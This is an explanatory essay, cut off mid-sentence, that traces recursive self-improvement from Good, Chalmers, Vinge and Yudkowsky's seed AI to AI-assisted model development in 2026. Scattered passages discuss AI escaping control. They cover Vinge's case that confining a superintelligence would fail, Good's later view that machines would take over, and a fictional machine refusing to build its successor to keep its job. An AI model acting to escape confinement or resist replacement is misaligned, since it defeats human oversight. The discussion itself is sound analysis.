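# Seed AI and AI-assisted AI development, and how early predictions compare with the record

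## Two ideas of how AI could improve AI

In the older idea of how AI could improve AI, a single program edits itself, gets better at editing itself, and so surpasses its makers. In the newer idea, thousands of AI agents write code, run experiments and check data inside a company building its next model, while people still choose what to build. An agent here is an AI model with software that lets it carry out multi-step tasks on a computer.

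In 1965, long before AI was used to improve AI, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that could outdo any human at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. From about 2001, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described a "seed AI", a program that starts weak and grows more capable by understanding and rewriting its own source code. Both ideas are now called recursive self-improvement, a process in which each improvement makes the system better at producing further improvements.

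In 2026, AI companies described something more like a busy research department. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, researchers often run several coding agents at once to write code and carry out experiments, while people set the priorities, assess the results and decide what to develop and deploy, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, from September 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave a similar account that June in *When AI builds itself*, which describes agents that run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. The idea of thousands of agents at each company comes partly from forecasts. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, from February 2026, predicts that the effective workforce of each leading developer will grow within a year or two from a few thousand to tens of thousands,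 and then to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it software.

Early theorists predicted how AI would help build AI, how quickly machine intelligence would rise once it did, and what would be left for people to do. AI now helps build AI, so these predictions can be compared with what has happened.

### How a large model is made

The leading AI systems are based on neural networks, which acquire their abilities through training rather than from instructions written by programmers. A network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes in numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a stored number called a weight, adds up the products and passes on a result. During training, an algorithm measures how far the network's output is from the desired one and slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have reduced the error. The network learns by repeating this process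 a very large number of times.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey for policymakers published in February 2026 with contributions from more than 100 experts, divides the making of such a system into six stages. First, developers collect text, images and other data, much of it from the internet, remove duplicates and harmful content, and put the rest into a standard form. In the second stage, pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. At this stage, a language model is trained mostly to predict the next piece of a text. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but is not yet much use as an assistant.

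In post-training, developers make the base model useful by training it further on selected examples, or by rewarding it for good outputs and penalising it for bad ones, which is called reinforcement learning. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer, so developers don't need a human to judge the outputs. Developers alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification.

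The fourth stage, system integration, joins the model to other software. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and other components. The developer then deploys the system to customers or its own staff, monitors it and updates it, often by further fine-tuning without repeating all of pre-training. In practice the stages overlap. The resources to develop a leading system from scratch now cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

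AI can start to help build AI at the internal deployment stage, when the company's own engineers can use a model to work on the data, code and tests for its successor. But the six stages do not include the decisions that come before them. Anthropic divides building a leading model into engineering, which covers writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training, and research, which covers deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results and choosing what to try next. The development pipeline is the whole sequence, from deciding what to try through to deployment.

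### What "its own code" means now

Source code is a set of instructions in a programming language. A programmer who wants a banking program to refuse overdrafts can find the lines that handle withdrawals, change them, and roughly predict the effect. A seed AI would improve itself by rewriting its own source code, so its abilities would need to be written as instructions that it could find and change in the same way.

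"Rewriting its own code" means something different for a large model than it did in 2001, because the model's abilities lie in its weights, billions of numbers set by training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that researchers still understand the inner workings of models poorly. A program could overwrite any of those numbers instantly, but nobody has a general way to tell which ones to change, and by how much, to make the model a better mathematician or engineer.

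AI systems still rely on ordinary source code as well as weights. Training code produces the weights. The harness, which some writers call scaffolding, turns the finished model into an agent by managing its prompts, memory, tools and search. People can read the harness, and so can the agent, which is why Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 research papers, regard changes to the harness as the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself. Such a change takes effect at once but leaves the model itself unchanged.

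An agent has to use training to change the model. It can alter the training code or data to produce a successor with new weights, or it can train existing weights further on material that a model has generated, which requires no new code. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on AI beyond human level, gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go by learning from its own games while its design stayed fixed. With either method, the agent changes the training that produces an ability and then has to test the result.

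In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes asking an AI system, as an ordinary user and in a single prompt, to train as large a language model from scratch as it could. The system did so without further help, and when he asked for a better version, it tried a range of improvements, apparently with some success. The new model was far less capable than the system that built it, which Conitzer finds unsurprising given how small a model the system could train with the computing power he had. One informal trial is weak evidence, but it suggests that carrying out the routine steps of training is no longer the hard part. Training a competitive successor also takes chips, data and months of work on a scale that few organisations can pay for, whereas a program that edits its own code would need none of that.

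### Four processes under one name

People use the term "recursive self-improvement" for quite different processes, so two statements from Anthropic in 2026 can both be true even though they seem to conflict. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, told *TIME* that recursive self-improvement "in the broadest sense" was already "a present phenomenon", as Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* reported. In Anthropic's June essay, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark used the term for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote, "We are not there yet."

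The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had tried to sort them out a decade earlier. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, distinguished three levels:

- Self-modification changes a program without making it better. Some computer viruses rewrite their own code to escape detection and go on doing exactly what they did before.
- Self-improvement makes a program better at its task, usually with shrinking gains. A genetic algorithm scores many candidate solutions, keeps the best and varies them, over and over, but its basic method is unlikely to turn into a fundamentally more capable one.
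- Recursive self-improvement requires the system to get better at getting better, and to be able to replace its whole approach more than once.

Under this scheme, a system that adds more of the same kind of memory does not count as recursively self-improving, because it gets no better at improving itself, but a system that designs a faster type of memory might. In 2015, Yampolskiy knew of no working example of recursive self-improvement.

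When judging what has happened since, it also matters whether an improvement comes once or repeatedly and whether people direct the work. These two distinctions give four cases.

The simplest case is a one-off improvement. Google DeepMind said in 2025 that one of its AI models had made its own training process more efficient, according to Transformer. Such a gain is useful, but it doesn't lead to further gains unless the resulting model finds them.

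A fixed improver can also improve another system repeatedly. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues at the company Weco AI built a system of this type, AIDE², and described it in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026). One agent proposes rewrites to the harness code of another. Each rewritten agent then attempts a set of AI research tasks on a fixed budget, and the system keeps the rewrite only if the agent's score on hidden data beats the best so far. In eight days the improver proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven, which raised the score from 0.703 to 0.778. The underlying models stayed the same, and so did the improver, which Weco's staff had developed over two years.

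Srikanth and colleagues call this loop recursive self-improvement, on the ground that each accepted rewrite becomes the agent that the next round edits. That is a looser standard than Yampolskiy's. Write *F* for the improver and *A* for the agent, and the loop is

*A*(next) = *F*(*A*(current)),

with *F* the same in every round. The process becomes recursive in the stricter sense only if gains in *A* find their way into *F*, so that later rounds have a better improver than earlier ones. Yudkowsky's definition of seed AI turned on the same point: as *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises it, self-improvement has to expand the system's capacity to improve, and better performance on tasks is not enough.

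Srikanth and colleagues at Weco tested whether the improved agent was also a better improver. They took the best agent from the first 50 steps of the run, put it in the improver's place, and compared it with the human-built improver over three runs each. The average final scores were 0.780 for the machine-improved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The machine-improved agent got near its final score in about half as many steps, but the researchers judged the result inconclusive because there were so few runs. The agent could evidently do the improver's job, but it remains unclear whether it did the job better, which recursion requires.

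Even a program that works on itself may gain little. Yampolskiy's example is a supercompiler, a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster. Applied to its own code, it might gain 20% in speed the first time, 3% the second and soon nothing. The figures are illustrative, but the gains would shrink whatever the exact numbers, because a faster supercompiler finds the same improvements sooner without finding new ones.

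The fourth case is recursive self-improvement with no human direction, which is what Favaro and Clark meant by the term. A process's gains can compound before it becomes autonomous. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the whole research operation, including its people, as the thing that improves. In that model, the loop can be largely closed while people still play a substantial part, provided the operation evaluates and absorbs the AI's contributions efficiently. A highly autonomous system may still contribute little if its results fail evaluation or never reach the next model.

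Opinions differ on whether AI development by mixed teams of people and AI counts as self-improvement. Yampolskiy classed it as "indirect" recursive improvement, but he thought "self-improvement" was the wrong word for the programmers and software tools of 2015, because the programmers were not getting cleverer. Genewein and colleagues use the term more broadly. For them "self" means only that the process feeds back into itself, and weak loops that include people are "arguably already at play", for instance where AI helps to write research code or plan experiments. In October 2026, Conitzer was in a working group that was trying to set conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement, and the group quickly found that it had to settle what the term meant. One question was whether it applies if people still carry out some steps but AI makes the whole process much faster, which Conitzer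 remarks already seems to be the case. Another was whether it applies if people only supply hardware and approve proposals. He warns that they may then go on approving steps that they no longer understand.

### What improves, and who checks it

Research on self-improvement has grown quickly, and 74% of the papers that Chen and colleagues surveyed in 2026 appeared that same year. They sort the papers first by what the system improves.

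| What improves | Example | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| The system's behaviour in use | A model drafts an answer, criticises it and revises it; an agent edits its own harness | 393 |
| The model, through training | A model learns from data or rewards that it generated itself | 340 |
| The evaluator | Researchers build or strengthen the tests and automated judges that define "better" | 318 |
| Research itself | A system proposes hypotheses, runs experiments or discovers algorithms | 139 |

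The remaining 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety. The improvements also differ in how long they last. A revised answer helps with only one task, changes to a harness accumulate, and training stores its results in the model's weights.

The survey's other dimension is who validates an improvement. In some work, a person reviews each change. In most work, a program tests or scores the changes, while people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own changes without human review.

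Chen and colleagues distinguish bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed outside standard, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system also changes the standard or the process of improvement. This distinction is separate from whether gains compound. AIDE² is bounded because its builders fixed both the scoring and the rule for accepting rewrites, and it would still have been bounded if the improved agent had turned out to be much better at making improvements.

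Nearly all of the 1,250 papers are about bounded self-refinement. The work inside the leading companies matters most, but outsiders can see only what those companies choose to publish, so the count is incomplete.

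## Good's 1965 argument about machines that design better machines

I. J. Good, who worked as a codebreaker with Alan Turing during the Second World War, came to the idea of an intelligence explosion through an interest in artificial neural networks. In December 1958 he gave a lecture at IBM on the perceptron, an early network that its inventor, Frank Rosenblatt, hoped would learn to tell shapes apart. The printed version, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), ends with a first sketch of the argument. Once people have built a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they can use it to design a better one. Good predicted that an "explosion" would then follow, and that machines would take over all the problems of science and technology.

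The best-known statement of this argument is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which appeared in 1965 and grew out of talks from 1962 and 1963. The argument takes up one paragraph. Most of the paper deals with how a brain might store and recall meanings, which Good thought the designer of an ultraintelligent machine would need to know.

### The argument step by step

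Good's paragraph makes six claims, in this order:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
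5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make,
6. provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

One round of improvement follows almost directly from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine. If people designed the first one, and it is a much better designer than they are, it should be able to improve on their best work, including itself. This would not hold if people had already reached the best possible design, because a better designer could then only work faster or more cheaply, but few people would expect human engineers to have reached that limit.

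An intelligence explosion requires much more than Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine, because it takes many rounds of machines designing better machines. The definition compares the first machine with people, but it doesn't establish how much better the second machine will be, or whether the second can design a third that improves on it by as much.

Suppose that each machine is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it. After 49 generations, the newest machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first. Now suppose that the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. Every machine still designs a better one, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Claims 1 to 3 are true in both cases, but only the first case is an explosion. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, without distinguishing between the two cases.

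### Chalmers's reconstruction

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers names the missing assumption, which is that there are no "defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision not to go on. Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that, absent defeaters, there will be AI within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+.

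Good's reasoning supports the last step, from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers calls the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and writes δ for the difference in intelligence between them. Each system AIₙ then creates a system AIₙ₊₁ that is more intelligent by at least δ, and enough of these steps lead to AI++. The chain continues only if increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and regards it as the most crucial assumption in the argument.

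The thesis only has to hold for one type of system that people can build, over enough generations to get far beyond the human level. The argument also works without assuming a single quantity called intelligence. Chalmers restates it for any ability that can be used to create systems with more of that ability, such as programming. An explosion in programming ability would then spread to science or diplomacy only to the extent that those abilities rise with it. Good didn't have to address that extent because he defined his machine as surpassing people at every intellectual activity.

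Chalmers defends the proportionality thesis against three objections. One is that human intelligence may already be close to the upper limit, but he thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach it. Another is that people may be unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves. He answers that they can probably learn to simulate physical systems such as brains, and then improve on them. Of the three, he takes diminishing returns most seriously, as in the series where each gain is half the previous one. He replies that small differences in design ability seem to make large differences to what gets designed. Turing was only somewhat more capable than an average person, yet he designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important.

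The example gives the thesis less support than it appears to, because the thesis is about products that become the next designers. Turing's computer was a great invention, but it was not a better designer than Turing. Turing also had mathematical training that most people of his time lacked. Chalmers himself claims only that the thesis has "some plausibility", and he adds that even if intelligence rose only a little, a large increase in speed would have some of the same effects.

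The journal that carried the article later published 26 responses to it. In one, the AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements approaches a limit. Chalmers, in a reply also titled *The Singularity*, pointed out that his definitions exclude such a series because every step must be at least δ. This answers the logical objection, but it remains open whether there will always be another step of that size. Chalmers agrees that this is the key issue, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 responses had concentrated on it.

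The same reply contains a parody of Good's argument, which Chalmers got from a teacher in one of his audiences. It defines a superteacher as someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Few people would accept this conclusion. It is unclear whether anyone could train a superteacher, a teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and the human brain can take in only so much. A defender of Good can answer that designing machines differs from teaching in these respects. That may be right, but then the case for an explosion depends on facts about design that Good's paragraph does not provide. Researchers have since tried to express such facts in equations.

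### New machines, not rewritten programs

Later writers often present Good's idea as being about a machine that improves itself. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from a book on the dangers of AI, paraphrases it as a rapid rise in intelligence as a machine "repeatedly self-improved, or simply made smarter machines". *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosophical critique, disputes the claim that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow through recursive self-improvement, and treats this claim as perhaps the best-known version of the hypothesis.

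Good wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all later ones, and he declined to guess what principles they would use. He mentioned self-improvement only once, when discussing a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. Good replied that this need not stop progress, because the machine might change little by little, "by acquiring new equipment", until nobody would recognise it.

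New equipment is hardware, and Good never describes a program that rewrites its own source code, which was Yudkowsky's later idea. Rewriting source code would also have suited the machine Good had in mind poorly, because that machine was a neural network whose abilities lay in the strengths of its connections.

Good's argument does not depend on programs that rewrite themselves, so it would be no weaker if they turned out to be a dead end. A company that uses AI to develop its next model is closer to what he described, though his machine already far surpasses people when the process begins and needs no help from them. Chalmers notes that the process could in principle start with a system well below human level that can still design a better one, but he thought it was not obvious that any such system would exist.

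### The condition about control

Barrat points out that people who quote Good's paragraph often leave out the condition about docility, and Chalmers's quotation stops just before it. The omission makes the "last invention" sound like a promise. Good's condition makes the benefit depend on the machine telling people how to control it, and they would need some reason to trust its instructions before they had the means to control it.

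Good saw the danger from the start. In his IBM lecture, he wrote that the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. In 1965 he half-jokingly estimated the value of an ultraintelligent machine. Another writer had estimated that the economist J. M. Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world, and Good suggested that the machine might be worth a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain".

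He still opened the 1965 paper by declaring that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He later changed his mind. Barrat found a biographical note that Good wrote for an award in 1998. In it, Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because he thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

### Good's other predictions

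In the 1965 paper, Good also predicted what the first ultraintelligent machine would be like, how people would teach it and when it would arrive. Most of these predictions are easier to check than his prediction of an intelligence explosion.

Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain a vast artificial neural network. He had observed in 1959 that most researchers were instead analysing particular activities, such as playing chess or proving theorems, and programming computers to carry them out. The leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks, so he picked the right approach, although he was wrong about how they would learn. In his scheme, a connection that helped to fire an artificial neuron had a small chance of becoming one step stronger, and an unused connection had a small chance of becoming one step weaker. Modern training calculates the adjustments from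 the network's error, with much less randomness.

Good also argued that "money and complication can be traded for ingenuity in design". He suggested that a carelessly designed machine with 10¹³ components might do as well as a well-designed one with 10⁹. Developers have since made this trade by training much larger networks on far more data and chips.

Good expected people to educate the machine partly by positive and negative reinforcement, much as they teach a child, and thought this would be easier if it had a robot body. Reinforcement learning is now a standard part of training language models, but it usually comes after pre-training on text, and the models learned to write without a body.

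Good's prediction about language has held up especially well. He wrote that the machine would need to use ordinary language very well, so that its instructor could teach it quickly and it could later teach the instructor. He thought natural language, or something like it, might even be essential to scientific imagination. He also believed that a neural network could learn what words mean from its training, before its designers had solved every problem in the theory of meaning. The agents that now write code and run experiments are built on language models that learned in roughly this way.

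Good was right about parallelism too. He compared the brain with the computers of his day and concluded that the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units working at once. Developers now train large models on vast numbers of chips running in parallel. But his proposal for connecting the units was not adopted. He suggested that each artificial neuron might contain a tiny radio transmitter and receiver. Neurons tuned to nearly the same frequency would be connected, and closer tuning would make the connection stronger. In a modern network, the strength of a connection is a number in a computer's memory, so each pair of neurons does not need its own physical link.

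Good expected that, until an ultraintelligent machine existed, the best intellectual work would come from people and machines in very close partnership. The machine would contribute speed and accuracy in routine calculation, and the person imagination. He didn't regard this division as fixed, since much of what takes imagination for an amateur chess player is routine for a master. In the AI companies of 2026, researchers choose the problems and agents do much of the work, which fits his description fairly well. But Good underestimated what the partnership would be used for. He thought that its successes, by about 1980, would persuade people to give large grants for further research. He did not suggest that people and machines might together design better machines, starting the process of improvement before anyone had built an ultraintelligent machine.

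The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, because it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if people could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. He gave no calculation, and nobody has been able to test the figure. AI has far outperformed people at some tasks and lagged behind them at others, so there has been no clear human-level machine whose cost one could double.

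Good also thought that most of the difficulty would be in building a machine as intelligent as an ape, because he found a baby's first grasp of the world more remarkable than anything it learns later. Developers instead had models that wrote fluent prose and working programs before they had robots with an ape's dexterity. In 1959 he had thought that a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was near a "critical size", so the world would go very quickly from having no very good machines to having a great many. AI became useful well before it was ultraintelligent, which counts against his reason for expecting such a quick transition.

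His dates were wrong. In the lecture he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which means between about 1972 and 1989. In 1965 he considered it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity, within the twentieth century. Nobody had built one by December 2026.

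### What Vinge added

The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge gave the idea a wider audience and a different emphasis. His essay *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), first presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, quotes Good's argument, including the condition about docility. Vinge called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence a "singularity" because he thought existing ways of predicting the future would no longer work after it.

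Good's 1965 argument doesn't include a timetable for the explosion. Vinge expected each generation of machines to arrive sooner than the last. Chalmers later pointed out that this combines two separate ideas, since designers could become faster without becoming more intelligent. If computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and the designers are programs running on the newest computers, then the first doubling takes two years, the next one year and the next six months. The total time never exceeds four years, however many doublings there are. Physical limits would eventually end the series, but a great deal could happen before then.

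Vinge also had less hope than Good of keeping such a machine under control. He thought it would no more be humanity's "tool" than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He thought confining it would fail too, and asked readers to imagine being imprisoned by people who thought a million times more slowly than they did. The prisoner could plan for a year in about half a minute of the jailers' time. Vinge called this advantage "weak superhumanity" because the prisoner is only faster. "Strong superhumanity" would be a difference in kind, and he doubted that even a thousand years of thinking at a dog's level would produce any human insight. He also thought strict built-in rules would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the more dangerous designs. For the same reason, he thought a ban would only ensure that someone else built one first.

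He predicted that if he was wrong, computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because people would have failed to automate the design work that further progress required. The world would have very powerful computers but no runaway growth in intelligence.

Good had written about a machine. Vinge listed four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

- Researchers develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
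- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhumanly intelligent entity.
- The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

All but the last depend on better hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Based on that trend, Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and the later date is still a few years away. Chalmers thinks hardware trends are a poor guide to such dates because finding the right algorithms is the harder problem.

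Vinge grouped networks and interfaces together as "intelligence amplification", which he thought was very likely a much easier route than AI alone. He reasoned that building on the minds people already have should be simpler than finding out what a mind is and then constructing one. But Good had noted in 1959 that it might be possible to copy the structure of the brain without understanding it. Modern developers have done something similar by training large networks whose inner workings they still understand poorly.

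AI has therefore advanced further without a theory of the mind than Vinge's reasoning would suggest. He also recommended research on teams of people and computers, including chess teams and decision software that takes as much guidance from users as it gives them information. An AI researcher in 2026 who directs several coding agents at once works in this kind of team.

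## Seed AI as a program that rewrites its own source code

Good's argument begins with a machine that already far surpasses people. Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the non-profit Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, wanted to start with a weak program that would help to build itself. In a November 1999 mailing-list message, he wrote that he expected a seed AI to rewrite its source code and architecture to become more intelligent, then use that intelligence to repeat the process until it reached the limits of its hardware or could develop nanotechnology.

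Yudkowsky set out a design for seed AI in *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001) and developed the theory in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), which Goertzel and Pennachin published in their 2007 collection *Artificial General Intelligence*. In the second paper, he defined a seed AI as "an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Most of that paper describes general intelligence, and only the last part is about seed AI, because Yudkowsky thought that a program needed some intelligence before it could apply any to its own design.

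### Five levels of organisation

Yudkowsky blamed many of AI's past failures on "physics envy", by which he meant the search for one simple principle behind intelligence. He thought of the mind as a large system of specialised parts that depend on one another, and he described it in five levels:

- Code is the lowest level, and consists of the programs and data structures that programmers write. Its equivalent in the brain is the neurons.
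- Sensory modalities, such as vision, pick out features like edges and shapes from raw input.
- Concepts, such as "red" or "light bulb", are reusable patterns that the mind learns from experience.
- Thoughts are temporary combinations of concepts. Anyone who imagines a triangular light bulb has combined two concepts to produce a new mental image.
- Deliberation is a sequence of thoughts that explains, predicts, plans or designs something.

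Programmers could write the first two levels directly, but the AI had to learn its concepts. Yudkowsky thought skipping levels had been the most damaging mistake in AI. As an example, he imagined a team that doesn't know how computers add. A processor adds two 32-bit numbers by applying a few rules to their digits, but the team tries to record every sum as a separate fact, which requires a table with eighteen billion billion entries. He suspected that many attempts to give computers common sense had gone wrong in a similar way.

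*Milestones for GISAI* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out the order in which the design in the first paper would be built. The programmers would get each part working alone, then make all the parts together produce a single thought planned in advance. They would write the first concepts by hand. With a handwritten concept of three, for example, the AI could recognise three billiard balls by recalling a group of three objects and matching them one to one with the balls. Later, the programmers would delete this concept and put the AI in a simulated world where the concept was useful, to test whether the AI would form it again unaided. Once the AI had some general intelligence, it would rewrite itself from its original programming language into machine code, the instructions a processor runs directly.

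### A sense for code

Yudkowsky expected an early AI to spend its time in simulated worlds, so he saw no need to copy human sight. He suggested giving it a sensory modality for something simpler, such as billiard balls or a large Go board. Another option was a modality for computer code, which would be more difficult but mattered most for a seed AI. He called this a codic modality, or "codic cortex", by analogy with the visual cortex.

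*What is a codic cortex?* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed giving an AI a sensory modality for code, so that it could take in a whole program at once, as people take in a scene. Human programmers read line by line and soon lose track of a long program. The modality might detect that a line uses the address of some data without first checking that the address is valid, much as the visual system detects an edge. One way to build it would be to run each line on a hundred typical inputs and a thousand random ones to get a statistical picture of what the line does. From such details, the modality would build up to broader features, such as whether the program consists of separate modules. The higher levels of the AI, not the modality, would write code, using what the modality detected.

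In *Levels*, Yudkowsky proposed testing such a modality on two programs that compute Fibonacci numbers, one recursive and one iterative. The programs look quite different on the page, but the modality should register them as the same piece of code, just as people see a chess pawn as the same object when it is tilted. Each number in the Fibonacci sequence (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on) is the sum of the two before it. To find the fortieth number, the recursive program calls itself to find the thirty-ninth and the thirty-eighth, and each of those calls does the same in turn. The iterative program starts with the first two numbers and keeps adding until it reaches the fortieth.

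The simplest recursive version makes more than 200 million calls to find the fortieth number, while the iterative version needs only 38 additions. An AI improving its own code would still need its higher levels to recognise that the two programs give the same answer and that the recursive one is much slower.

No program can decide, for every possible pair of programs, whether they always give the same results, but Yudkowsky's proposal did not require this. Human vision works only on the kinds of scene people encounter, and he thought that a sensory modality for code that worked equally well on all possible programs would probably be extracting the wrong information.

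He expected a codic modality to give AI a large advantage, because people have no such sense and are "not very good programmers" even at their best. An AI with this modality might surpass people at programming before it matched them in general intelligence. Foresight Institute's *Singularity and the codic cortex* disputes this. It accepts that computers are fast at the bookkeeping in programming, but argues that the hard part is inventing new concepts and understanding the program's subject, which takes the whole mind. It adds that people already get better at programming by inventing better languages and algorithms, without rearranging their brains.

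The objection is a good argument against a specialised module, but Yudkowsky's prediction did not depend entirely on the module. By 2026, AI agents were doing much of the programming at leading AI companies while still lagging behind people at other kinds of work. These agents had no hand-built sense for code. Their language models process code as text and learned programming largely from programs that people had written.

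### How skill at programming would feed back

In Yudkowsky's account, a mind's subsystems, such as memory, give rise to general talents, such as noticing similarities. These talents combine with acquired expertise to produce competence in a particular field, such as programming. People can use their competence to gain more expertise, but they cannot reprogram their own neurons. A seed AI could use its programming skill to improve its own subsystems, including its memory. If the better memory made it a better programmer, it could then perhaps improve its memory again.

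He called this strong self-improvement. In weak self-improvement, each advance makes others easier, but the process that produces the advances stays roughly the same. Human culture is an example, since knowledge helps people acquire more knowledge, but their brains have hardly changed. The AIDE² system is also weakly self-improving by this definition, because its improver stayed the same.

Yudkowsky did not think strong self-improvement would have large effects at first. When the AI rewrites one of its components, the component's design comes to depend partly on the AI's own intelligence, so any later gain in intelligence gives the AI a chance to improve the component again. But this second improvement need not lead to a third. If the AI has rewritten only a few small parts of itself, the extra gains will be small compared with what the programmers achieve.

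### Four epochs of human and AI work

Yudkowsky divided development into four epochs, according to how much of the improvement comes from people and how much from the AI. He described them in general terms, but the component that searches the AI's memory can illustrate all four.

1. The AI is no more use than an optimising compiler, an ordinary program that translates source code into machine code and makes it run faster. Suppose the memory search repeats the same calculation a million times inside a loop. The AI moves the calculation outside the loop, so that it happens only once. The search is faster, but its method hasn't changed.
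2. The AI understands a handful of its components and can improve them. It finds that the memory search checks every stored item in turn, and adds an index so that it checks only the likely matches. This does not noticeably speed up the project. Very occasionally, a major improvement by the programmers triggers another by the AI. If they make it better at reasoning about sorted data, for instance, it might return to the index and reorganise it.
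3. Development is "strongly" programmer-dominated. The AI may do much of the work, such as testing the memory system, fixing its faults and adapting it to new hardware, and the system may no longer function without it. But it is a programmer who thinks of searching for analogies as well as for close matches. Nearly all overall progress still depends on human creativity.
4. Development is "weakly" programmer-dominated. The AI and the programmers both invent new ways to search for analogies, so their improvements are of roughly the same kind. People still contribute more, because they are better at it or because they have more working time, for example if there are many of them or the AI runs slowly.

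The third and fourth epochs differ in the kind of work the AI does, so its share of the code is not a measure of which epoch a project has reached. A project could have an AI write almost every line and still be in the third epoch if all the important ideas came from people. In OpenAI's account of its research in 2026, people still set the priorities, which is closer to the third epoch than the fourth, although the company's agents work on new models and not on themselves.

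Yudkowsky also had separate scales for how well the AI understands code and for how its self-improvements proceed:

| Epoch | Understanding of code | Course of self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| First | The AI can alter code without changing the underlying method | It applies a fixed set of routines until they find nothing more |
| Second | It can tell that two ways of storing a list serve the same purpose | More computing power finds more improvements, but each costs far more than the last |
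| Third | It can link a simple measure, such as how quickly it recalls a concept, to particular algorithms, and so invent and test new ones | It rarely runs out of improvements to make, but only the programmers' work opens up new kinds |
| Fourth | It can trace how its source code produces its intelligence, and add something new that contributes to it | Some of its own improvements open up new kinds |

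A fourth scale, for overall intelligence, runs from "tool-level" AI through "prehuman" to "infrahuman", which has the same basic character as human intelligence but is substantially inferior. An AI can be further along on one scale than on another. Yudkowsky also warned that an AI that can invent an algorithm may not be able to invent a better one than the programmers have.

All the scales stop before the AI matches people. He acknowledged this and explained that AI researchers generally regarded anything further as taboo. The obvious next epochs were one in which the AI contributed as much as the programmers, then one in which it contributed more. He thought that beyond some point progress could continue without programmers.

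### The ladder and the dominoes

Continued progress depended on what Yudkowsky called the ladder question, which is whether an AI that makes all the improvements it can find at its current level of ability will then be able to find more. If not, it stops improving until a programmer helps.

He also compared improvements to dominoes, an idea that goes back at least to the section on "domino enhancement" in *Coding a Transhuman AI* (Yudkowsky, 1998). The effect of pushing over one domino depends mostly on how the others stand. Similarly, the effect of an improvement includes all the further improvements it triggers, so a small cause can have a very large effect.

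A simple calculation shows why this could produce a sharp change. Suppose that each improvement triggers *r* others on average, and that each of these also triggers *r* more. When *r* is less than 1, a single improvement by a programmer leads to a total of

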